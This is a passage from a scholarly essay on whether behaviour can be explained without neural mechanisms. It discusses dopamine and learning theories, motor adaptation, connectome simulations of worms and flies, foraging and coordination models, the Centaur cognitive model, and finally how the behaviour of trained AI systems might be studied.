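Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) raised further doubts in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*. They trained mice to press a lever with the left forelimb. Destroying dopamine neurons on the right side of the brain, which controls that limb, impaired the presses much more than destroying those on the left. A general loss of motivation would not explain this difference, and the mice were as keen to drink as before. The team then silenced dopamine neurons for two seconds, or activated them for one, as a mouse was about to press. Neither changed the speed or size of the presses. Levodopa, the standard drug for Parkinson's disease, restored vigorous presses by raising the steady level of dopamine without bringing back its rapid fluctuations.

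*A mechanism linking dopamine’s roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation*, however, reports that brief dopamine signals quickly and lastingly change how likely a mouse is to move. The two findings may be compatible, since a signal could affect how readily an animal makes its next movement without affecting one already under way.

Mazzoni's experiment therefore helped neuroscientists to look for signals of vigour, and they found some. Its explanation of why patients are slow is much less certain. Herz and Brown's objections also come mostly from studies of behaviour, so they weaken that explanation more than they weaken the case for behavioural research.

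### Several processes behind one learning curve

Researchers often study motor learning by asking people to move a cursor to a target while a computer rotates the cursor's path, say by 45 degrees. People miss at first, then improve smoothly over many attempts. Researchers who followed Marr's early work on the cerebellum had made considerable progress in showing how its circuitry learns from errors, so that circuitry is an obvious candidate to explain the improvement.

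In 2006 Mazzoni and Krakauer told people to counter the cursor's rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target 45 degrees away. The cursor hit the correct target at once, but over the following attempts people began to miss again, by more and more. Some process was still correcting for the difference between where they aimed and where the cursor went, even though the correction made them worse at the task.

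Jordan Taylor, Krakauer and Richard Ivry measured the two processes separately in 2014 by asking people to report their aim before each reach. If someone aims 30 degrees to the side and the hand moves 42 degrees to the same side, the remaining 12 degrees come from unintended adaptation. People changed their aim quickly, while the unintended part grew slowly, and the two added up to what looked like a single learning curve. Krakauer and colleagues add reinforcement learning as a third process, and report that the balance among the three depends on the instructions and on whether people can see the cursor throughout the movement.

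This is strong evidence for the value of careful behavioural work. Someone who could compare recordings from the cerebellum only with the overall curve would have tried to explain too much with one circuit. But this doesn't mean researchers should have left the cerebellum until later. In 2010 Taylor and colleagues gave the aiming instruction to people with cerebellar damage, whose aim drifted off target less than healthy people's did. This linked the unintended correction to the cerebellum, roughly where the circuit theory had placed learning from errors.

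### Reward prediction error

The most cited success for behaviour-first research began with an experiment on rats. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise signalled a shock, then added a light to the noise. The light also came before every shock, but the rats learned very little about it, apparently because the noise had already told them what to expect. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this result, which psychologists call blocking, with a simple rule that applies to rewards as well as shocks:

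δ = r − V

new V = V + α × δ

V is the reward an animal expects after a cue, r is the reward it gets, and δ is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α sets how much of each error the animal uses to correct its expectation. The table gives an example with a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.2 and no reward on the eleventh trial.

| Trial | Expected reward | Actual reward | Prediction error | New expectation |
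|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | 0.71 |

Blocking follows from this. Once the first cue predicts the outcome, the prediction error is close to zero, so the animal learns almost nothing about a second cue added to the first.

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to errors that arise from moment to moment. In their version, called temporal difference learning, the error is:

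δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. If an animal has learned that juice follows a cue, and the cue arrives unexpectedly, the expected reward suddenly rises. The cue therefore produces a positive error, and the juice, which the animal now expects, produces almost none.

Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys, partly to understand their role in movement. The neurons fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. After the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due. In 1997, Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Schultz pointed out that this pattern matched the temporal difference error.

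The match led to further tests. In 2001 Schultz's group found that dopamine neurons responded weakly to a blocked cue, as the rule predicts. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats just as an expected reward arrived, which should imitate a positive error. The rats then learned about a new cue, although blocking would normally have prevented this.

This is impressive support for behavioural theory, because Rescorla and Wagner wrote their rule without knowing what dopamine neurons do. But Schultz wasn't trying to test the rule when he made the first recordings. The theory gave researchers a way to interpret a neural finding they already had.

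### The challenge to prediction error

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that this interpretation was wrong. They proposed that when a mouse gets a reward, it learns by looking back to see whether a cue came before the reward more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause. Their model, ANCCR, reproduces many of the classic results, so they designed eleven tests to distinguish it from prediction error.

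In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the dopamine response should be largest for the first drops, when the mice least expect them, and then fall slightly. Instead, the response rose in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the start. In another test, the dopamine response to a cue appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation of the reward. Jeong and colleagues concluded that all the results fitted ANCCR better than prediction error.

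*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) defends temporal difference learning. Mice first learned that an odour predicted a reward, then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. If the mice had learned by looking back from each reward to the cues before it, the results should have been the same in both cases, because both included rewards that the first odour had not preceded.

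Temporal difference learning can explain the result if the mouse also learns what to expect between trials. Suppose the odour signals a future reward worth 1. If the mouse otherwise expects nothing, the odour produces a prediction error of 1. If unannounced rewards have raised its background expectation to 0.4, the error is only 0.6. But the prediction depends on how the mouse represents the time between trials, which the modeller has to choose. Hull's theory had a similar problem with its hidden quantities.

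The researchers who proposed ANCCR published new evidence for it in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). They taught mice that either of two tones might be followed by sugar water, then stopped rewarding tone A. Mice that heard only tone A during this stage soon licked to it again when its rewards returned. Other mice continued to get rewards after tone B. Four in ten of these mice never relearned tone A, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it. The same happened when the rewards after tone B began only after the mice had stopped responding to tone A, sometimes days later. ANCCR predicts this because each reward that doesn't follow tone A weakens the backward association. In rival models, the mice would already have stored the old memory safely.

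Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice given a cue and reward about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to learn, while mice that waited ten minutes between trials needed only about nine. Both groups therefore learned after roughly an hour and a half of training. Standard prediction error models let the researcher choose the learning rate, so they would not have predicted that the two groups would need about the same training time. ANCCR explains this by making learning from each reward proportional to the time since the last one.

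Supporters of prediction error have also revised their account. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) found that mice licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to the cue, even after they had learned the task. The researchers propose that dopamine signals prediction error but also affects licking directly. If they are right, licking is an imperfect measure of what a mouse has learned, which makes the evidence on both sides harder to interpret.

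The dispute is still open, and there are other candidates. Barter, Li and colleagues (2015) found in *Beyond reward prediction errors* that the velocity or acceleration of freely moving mice could explain the activity of their dopamine neurons. Behavioural theory led researchers to a neural signal that matters for learning and predicted much about when that signal appears, but it may have led them to the wrong calculation. The relation that Burke and colleagues found is a regularity in behaviour, so a better account of learning could also come from behavioural research.

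### Discoveries that began in the brain

The best-known case on the other side began in 1953, when the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards the patient, whom researchers called H.M., could hold a conversation and keep a few numbers in mind, but he could not form lasting new memories of events.

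The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer mistakes over three days of practice, although each day he did not remember having done the task before. The effects of his brain injury were good evidence that "memory", an everyday term researchers had used as a single category, covers abilities that depend on different parts of the brain.

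Behaviour-first researchers can fairly reply that Milner made the discovery with behavioural tests, and that philosophers had distinguished habits from memories of events long before. But that was one of many distinctions people had proposed. H.M. gave researchers a strong reason to take it seriously, because he had lost one ability and kept the other.

Place cells are a clearer example of a discovery made by recording, and the recordings led researchers to a behavioural question they could test. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fired when the rat was in a particular part of its enclosure. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that the hippocampus provides a map. In 1982 Richard Morris, O'Keefe and others tested whether rats needed the hippocampus to find places by putting them in cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the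 surface. Rats with hippocampal damage had great difficulty learning where the hidden platform was, but could swim to one they could see.

Tolman, however, had argued in 1948 that rats form "cognitive maps". In one of his experiments, rats learned a roundabout route to food, then found the route blocked and had to choose among many new paths. More than a third chose one that led close to where the food had been, though a lamp near the food may have guided them. O'Keefe and Nadel took the term from Tolman, so their theory drew partly on behavioural research even if the first recordings did not.

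Grid cells are harder to trace to earlier research on behaviour. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues described neurons next to the hippocampus that each fire at many places in an enclosure, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. No one watching a rat in a maze had reason to expect this. Researchers have used the pattern to propose ways an animal might keep track of its position as it moves, but they still disagree about exactly what grid cells are for. Krakauer could therefore say that they have not finished working back from the neurons to the algorithm.

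### What a wiring diagram can predict

Complete wiring diagrams provide a newer test. If the mechanism-first view is right, knowing every connection between neurons should help researchers predict what an animal does. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of these connections in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains that some parts were missing, including many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's underside.

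The map was useful even before it was published in full. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the connections it showed to choose which neurons to destroy with a laser, and worked out much of the circuit that makes a worm back away from a touch. But they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. Krakauer and colleagues complained in 2017 that researchers still had a "frustratingly incomplete" understanding of how the worm's structure produces its behaviour.

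In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head with light, recorded the responses of the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because chemicals also carry signals between neurons that have no direct connection. The wiring map does not show these signals.

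Researchers can now add such measurements to their models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the neurons that control forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled into a state that favoured forward movement. This is progress, but the modellers no longer relied on the wiring alone.

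In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with well over 100,000 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used it to build a very simple simulation, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Incoming signals change a simulated neuron's voltage, which gradually returns to its resting level. The neuron fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above that level. A signal raises or lowers the voltage depending on which chemical the sending neuron probably uses, and its effect grows with the number of connections between the two neurons. The team took almost every value from earlier research and adjusted only the strength per connection, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons strongly activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed.

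The simulation's result depended on the real wiring. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire every time, but when the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The team then used light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in living flies, to see whether the fly raised the part of its proboscis that MN9 controls.

| | Flies raised the proboscis | Flies did not |
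|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted that they would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Simulation predicted that they would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The simulation was right about 95% of the types. That figure overstates its success, because predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87% of them. But finding 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm is still very good. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, including some about how flies groom their antennae, the simulation was right 91% of the time, or 84% if this experiment is excluded.

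It also corrected a belief about behaviour. Earlier work had suggested that certain taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attract flies to low levels of salt. In the simulation, activating them made MN9 fire less. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but not to strong sugar water, as in the simulation.

The simulation missed a neuron type called Phantom, which may work by releasing other neurons from inhibition. It probably missed Phantom because simulated neurons are silent until something activates them, so switching on a neuron that inhibits others often has no effect. The simulation also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on chemical signals that the simulation leaves out.

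Shiu and colleagues brought a lot of behavioural knowledge to their simulation. They knew which neurons detect sugar, which motor neuron to watch and what a hungry fly does when it tastes something sweet. They chose feeding and grooming partly because earlier researchers had studied both well. The wiring then helped them find the steps between sensation and movement. They did not learn from it that a fly has a feeding response, or when feeding is worth the risk.

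Later simulations have relied on behavioural knowledge in other ways. In 2025 Pugliese and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, which works like a spinal cord, and activated neurons already known to make flies walk. The simulated leg neurons fired rhythmically, and the team traced the rhythm to a possible circuit of three neurons. In the same year Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a detailed virtual fly body that could walk and fly. They trained an artificial neural network to control it by imitating recordings of real flies walking and flying, without using the fly's wiring.

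Behavioural research still guides the study of maps of neural connections. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) traced the connections of touch-sensing neurons in the bristles on a fly's head. They already knew that flies clean different parts of the head in a sequence and aim each movement at the spot that was touched. This gave them a reason to ask whether neighbouring bristles connect to similar circuits.

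### How much the record can settle

Both sides are selective in their examples. Krakauer worked on the studies of Parkinson's disease and motor adaptation that his 2017 article uses as examples, and his co-author Malcolm MacIver worked on the electric fish. They had good reason to choose research they knew well, but their examples are not a random sample. They do not count Hull's postulates or Tinbergen's hydraulic model among the results of starting from behaviour. Admirers of place cells seldom mention the half-century of argument over the theta rhythm, which is recorded in the same part of the brain.

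It is also hard to say when a line of research began. O'Keefe made his recordings before he had a theory of maps, but Tolman had already proposed that rats form them. Rescorla and Wagner had written the prediction error rule before Schultz made his recordings, though no one had yet applied it to dopamine. Either case could count for either side, depending on the starting date chosen.

Behavioural research helped most when it specified a problem closely enough for researchers to recognise a solution, as with the owl, or when it separated processes that a single measurement had combined. It was less reliable for identifying the right mechanism among several that could produce the behaviour. Neural research was better at that, as the gerbil recordings show, and it sometimes revealed something that no behavioural theory had suggested. This record justifies careful behavioural work in almost any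 project that aims to explain behaviour, but it does not establish that such work should usually come first.

Fly researchers could now run a fairer test of whether studying behaviour first helps. They could choose behaviours whose circuits nobody has traced and ask two groups to predict which neurons are important. Both groups would get the wiring map and a list of sensory and motor neurons, but only one could study the behaviour in detail before making its predictions. Both would have to record their predictions before anyone activated a neuron, so that neither side could choose its cases afterwards.

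## Can an explanation of behaviour be complete without a mechanism?

Researchers who agree to study behaviour and neurons together could still disagree about when an explanation is complete. Autonomists think a behavioural account can be complete by itself, while mechanists think it must also describe the parts.

### What mechanists require

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

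The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 show how demanding it is to require that an explanation describe the mechanism. They reproduce the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre by adding up the currents of sodium, potassium and other ions, which are real components of the mechanism. They also contain three quantities, n, m and h, which Hodgkin and Huxley adjusted to fit their measurements. Biologists learned years later that these correspond to gates in the channels that let ions through. The philosopher Carl Craver considers the 1952 model a sketch of an explanation at best, because it leaves out the gates. Other philosophers think that the currents had already explained the impulse.

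Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, extend the idea of a sketch to psychology. A psychologist might say that people remember a phone number by holding it in a short-term store and rehearsing it. If that is true, something in the brain must store and rehearse the number, but the psychologist has not said what. Once neuroscientists fill in the missing structures, the psychologist's account becomes part of a full mechanistic explanation.

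The reductionist Bickle went further in a 2003 book, arguing that once neuroscientists can explain a behaviour in terms of molecules and cells, the psychological account no longer explains anything and is useful only as a guide to research.

One objection is that psychologists who never meant to describe a mechanism's parts have not described them incompletely. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* argues that Piccinini and Craver use reasons about what psychological analyses should be to defend a claim about what they are. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out the parts does not create a separate kind of explanation. But psychologists also describe tasks, such as remembering a number correctly, and Rumana argues that psychological analysis is distinct if a task remains the same task whatever mechanism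 performs it.

Weiskopf (2011) argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that good psychological models may divide up a system differently from the way its mechanism is organised. One of his examples is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of how people recognise objects. The model groups the features of each part of an object by making the units that detect them fire together, using links that work infinitely fast. No brain could contain such links, but the model still shows how timing might keep an object's parts distinct.

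According to Mark Povich, who sides with the mechanists, the two camps agree on what an explanation should achieve. Both hold, as Woodward does, that it should let us work out what would happen if things were different and help us control the outcome. They disagree about which models can do this, so it makes sense to look at which questions we can and cannot answer with particular models.

### When should an animal leave a patch of food?

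Suppose that a bird eats berries from scattered bushes. It finds them quickly at first, then more slowly as each bush empties. If it leaves too early it spends most of its time travelling, and if it leaves too late it wastes time on a nearly empty bush. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave. If the bird gains g(t) berries in t minutes, and takes T minutes to reach the next bush, its average rate is:

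R = g(t) / (T + t)

Setting the derivative of R to zero shows that the rate is highest when:

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The left side is how fast the bird is finding berries at that moment, and the right side is its average rate, including travel time. So the bird should leave when its current rate falls to the average, a result called the marginal value theorem.

As an invented example, suppose g(t) = 60t / (t + 4), so a bush holds 60 berries and the bird finds half of them in four minutes. The best time to stay is then 2√T minutes.

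| Travel time | Best time to stay | Berries from each bush | Average rate, including travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 20 | 6.7 a minute |
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 30 | 3.8 a minute |
| 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 | 2.4 a minute |
| 16 minutes | 8 minutes | 40 | 1.7 a minute |

Richard Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 with great tits, which searched an aviary for pieces of mealworm hidden in pots of sawdust. He imitated longer journeys by fitting the pots with lids that were harder to remove. The birds stayed longer at those pots, and the times fitted the theory well once he allowed for the energy the birds used.

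The theorem explains why great tits stay longer when travel takes longer, and it would explain the same pattern in a species with a different brain. A map of the neural circuit would not improve that explanation. Chirimuuta defends similar explanations within neuroscience. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to a small patch of stripes. Their responses specify the stripes' position and spacing together as precisely as is mathematically possible. Chirimuuta argues that this helps explain why the neurons respond as they do, whatever cells and synapses produce the response.

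Mechanists can reply that a policy does not arise just because it is best. Natural selection or learning must have led the birds to it, and both are causal processes, even if they are not parts of a circuit. The birds also need some way to decide when to leave. In 1979 Jeff Waage proposed that a parasitic wasp's tendency to stay in a patch fades with time and rises again whenever it lays an egg. In 2011 Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt recorded neurons in monkeys whose responses grew with each decision to stay, until they reached a level at which the monkey left.

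Either process could come close to the best policy in ordinary conditions, but each could fail in its own way if food suddenly became scarce, and the theorem cannot be used to predict how. Peter Nonacs also found in a 2001 review that animals usually stay longer than the theorem predicts. A theorist can add another drawback of leaving, such as the risk of meeting a predator on the way, but should measure it separately, because otherwise the theorem could be made to fit almost any delay.

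### One equation for two fingers

Dynamical models explain behaviour by the form of its change over time. Point both index fingers forward and wag them in parallel, both to the left and then both to the right. As you speed up, you will probably slip into a mirror-image pattern, with the fingertips moving together and then apart. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this switch with one variable, φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

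V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

V works like a landscape in which φ rolls downhill and settles in a valley. V always has a valley at 0°, the mirror-image pattern. Its curvature at 180°, the parallel pattern, is 4b − a, so it has a valley there only if b/a is above ¼. Moving faster lowers b/a, and once it falls below ¼, the valley at 180° becomes a hilltop and the fingers can maintain only the mirror-image pattern. The model also predicts that the parallel pattern will become unsteady just before the switch, as its valley gets shallower, and Kelso's experiments confirmed this.

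None of these quantities stands for a part of the nervous system, so the model fails Kaplan and Craver's test. But an experiment that Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey published in 1990 suggests that the model is more than a convenient description. Two people sat side by side, each swinging one leg and watching the other person's. As they sped up, they also switched from one pattern to the other. No nerve runs between two people, so wiring between the limbs cannot explain the switch in both cases.

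*Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) makes a similar argument about single neurons. Neurons with quite different ion channels can all start firing very slowly when their input just passes a threshold, and fire faster as it increases. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that, close to the threshold, the equations for all such neurons reduce to the same simple equation. Ross argues that this reduction explains why the neurons behave alike, because it shows that their differences do not matter. Kaplan and Craver hold that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant details. They could answer that details that make no difference are not relevant, but then the best explanation of the neurons' shared behaviour may mention very few of their parts.

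### Reproducing a flock

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules. Each bird avoided collisions with nearby flockmates, matched their speed and direction, and stayed close to them. The simulation had no leader and no plan for the flock, yet the flocking looked natural. Reynolds showed that rules like these can produce a flock, but other rules might do so too.

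Reynolds's simulated birds responded to flockmates within a certain distance. In 2008 Michele Ballerini and colleagues tested that idea on starlings over Rome, using photographs from several positions to work out each bird's location in three dimensions. A starling's nearest neighbours tend to be at its side rather than directly in front or behind. The team took this pattern as a sign that the birds were responding to one another, and found that it disappeared beyond about the sixth or seventh nearest neighbour in both sparse and dense flocks. A fixed distance would not produce this result, because when the birds in a flock spread out to twice their usual spacing, only an eighth as many are within the same distance.

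Another of the three rules, that each animal matches its neighbours' direction, may not apply to some fish. In 2011 two teams, led by Yael Katz and James Herbert-Read, tracked shoals and found little evidence that the fish followed this rule. The fish mainly changed speed and moved towards or away from their neighbours, and this was enough to line them up.

These corrections support the behaviour-first side in one respect, because they required no neural recordings. The researchers needed measurements for which the possible rules predicted different results, and a simulation that merely looks right cannot provide such measurements.

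Whether the rule is a mechanism also depends on whose behaviour it explains. A flock is made of birds, so a rule for how each bird responds to its neighbours describes the flock's mechanism. For a single starling, the same rule is a regularity in behaviour that still needs explaining. In 2013 George Young and colleagues calculated that attending to six or seven neighbours gives the best balance between keeping the flock together and the effort of watching more birds. But a starling may also be unable to track more than that. To find out, researchers would have to study how its eyes and brain follow moving objects.

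### Centaur: prediction without a theory

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in many tasks without any explicit rule for how people make them. They converted data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, into text. They then added a small set of parameters (adjustable numbers) to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained the added ones to predict each choice from the text before it.

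Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score was 0.44 and theirs was 0.56, where lower is better. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the other models. It also did well on some new experiments, including a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Its internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did.

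The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models, because the team fitted one set of parameters to everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points this out and also explains how good predictions can mislead. Suppose that people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will usually be right, because they seldom switch. But if the model is used to play the game, it will never switch, even when the machine it has been choosing becomes the worse one.

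When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a game like this, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. They compared it with a simulated learner rather than real people, so this is limited evidence that Centaur is unlike people. They also tested it on a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this effect, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do. The two teams measured different features of its play, and the conflict remains unresolved.

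Critics have also asked what information Centaur uses. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse, but they were still better than those of the psychological models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) ran a broader test on eight smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by only 16%. Hiding what participants saw and the results of their choices made the predictions worse than chance. So these models depend heavily on the content of an experiment, even if they make little use of its instructions.

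None of this makes Centaur an explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur could have learned equally well from data in which people's memories improved with time or people remembered long lists better than short ones. A theory of memory should rule out such results. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports that it recalls more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times.

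The marginal value theorem does not refer to neurons either, and it predicts far less than Centaur, but it identifies something that the behaviour depends on, the travel time, and predicts what will happen if that changes. Mechanists who might take Centaur's shortcomings as proof that explanation requires parts would therefore need a further argument. Oh and Gobet suggest a more modest use for models like Centaur: estimating how predictable people's choices are. A psychologist could then see how much of that predictability a theory misses. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters can make these estimates about as well as Centaur for familiar experiments, though larger models do better on new ones.

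### From predictions to readable models

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to study how people choose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them favourably. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people count the favourable ratings and rely on the best expert only to break a tie. The team then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted but this rule had missed. In these cases, people had preferred a product with fewer favourable ratings when a more reliable expert approved of it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. The new model fitted as well as Centaur, scoring 71.7 against Centaur's 72.5 and the strict rule's 181.7, where lower is better.

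Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb, counting and following the best expert, rather than adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. That may be right, but the choices are weak evidence for it. In their equations, counting gives every expert a weight of 1, while following the best expert gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two, with 20% for counting and 80% for the best expert, gives weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Someone who added up the ratings with those weights would make the same choices.

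Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, write that automated discovery faces a general problem because a search can produce different programs that predict identical behaviour. They suggest using neural recordings to decide between the programs, since these may calculate different things before making the same choice.

Other methods are designed to produce a readable model from the start. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of only one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people, often more accurately than classical models did. The networks were small enough for the researchers to plot how each reward changed a network's preference, and the plots showed patterns the classical models missed, such as learning rates that vary. But the networks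 needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject to outperform the classical models, unless a larger network trained on many subjects was used to help train them. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes a way to turn networks like these into short equations.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, instead had a language model write and revise short programs. These programs predicted the choices of three species better than the best existing models did. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* presents a similar method that also rewards simplicity. Some of the new predictions from its programs held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data. This is better evidence for the programs than a close fit, because the search had not selected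 them for those predictions.

Readable programs can still be poor explanations. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, warn that a search for accurate predictions often produces implausible models, or models whose parameters cannot be determined from the data. Their method rejects programs with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters. These steps reduce the number of candidates but cannot distinguish between two plausible programs that always make the same choices.

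### After damage and outside the normal range

An explanation of behaviour can be complete without a mechanism for some questions, such as why species with different brains all stay longer in a patch when the next one is far away, or why people switch from one pattern of finger movement to another as they speed up. For these questions, a description of neurons would add little to the marginal value theorem or the finger equation, and a mechanist who calls them only sketches has to say what it would add.

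The same models cannot predict some effects of brain damage. In 2002 Steven Kennerley and colleagues studied people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. When these patients drew circles continuously with both hands, their hands drifted out of time with each other, but their hands stayed together if they paused between circles. Researchers could describe this loss with the finger equation by making both a and b smaller, but only after observing it. Nothing in the equation connects those numbers to the corpus callosum or implies that pausing would make a difference.

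Behavioural experiments can extend a model to new conditions, as Ballerini's team did by comparing sparse and dense flocks. But two programs that make the same choices under every condition tested so far may make different choices under a new one. Knowing which program the brain runs would let researchers predict those choices before observing them.

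## Can the behaviour of a trained AI system be explained without describing its internal mechanisms?

The marginal value theorem explains how long a great tit stays in a patch by describing the problem the bird faces. Researchers can try the same approach with an artificial neural network, a program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and supply data. A training program then changes the weights, a little at a time, to improve the network's score. The weights and the activity they produce correspond to an animal's neural mechanism, and the objective, the data and the other pressures of training correspond to the problem the animal faces.

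AI developers know the training objective because they wrote it, whereas biologists have to infer which problems shaped an animal's ancestors. Developers can also train a second network with one thing changed and see how its behaviour differs. If any complex behaviour can be explained by the problem it was shaped to solve, the behaviour of trained AI systems ought to be a good candidate.

### From animal behaviour to machine behaviour

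In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a field called "machine behaviour" in a *Nature* article of that name. They wanted researchers to study AI systems partly as ethologists study animals, by observing what the systems do in their surroundings, and they adapted Tinbergen's four questions to do so. For a program that recommends videos, causation covers how it picks the next video, and development covers how its training data shaped those picks. Survival value can be replaced by what the program does for the company that runs it, and evolution by which earlier programs its designers copied. Companies often keep their code secret, so outsiders may have only the behaviour to study.

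*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) takes an approach close to ordinary ethology. It describes ForageWorld, a simulated environment in which artificial agents have to explore, remember patches of food and stay alive. The agents were "model-free", meaning that their designers gave them no separate model of the world to plan with. They still developed structured exploration, a memory for patches and a form of planning, much like those of foraging insects and rodents. A record of each agent's rewards would not have revealed any of this.

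Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also use Marr's levels in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They compare the difficulty of understanding language models to the older difficulty of understanding the human mind, and match established methods from cognitive science to each level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models differ from brains in that engineers understand their hardware very well. But engineers still find it hard to say what any particular weight is for, or what procedure the network follows to reach a decision, so understanding the hardware has not given them an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level.

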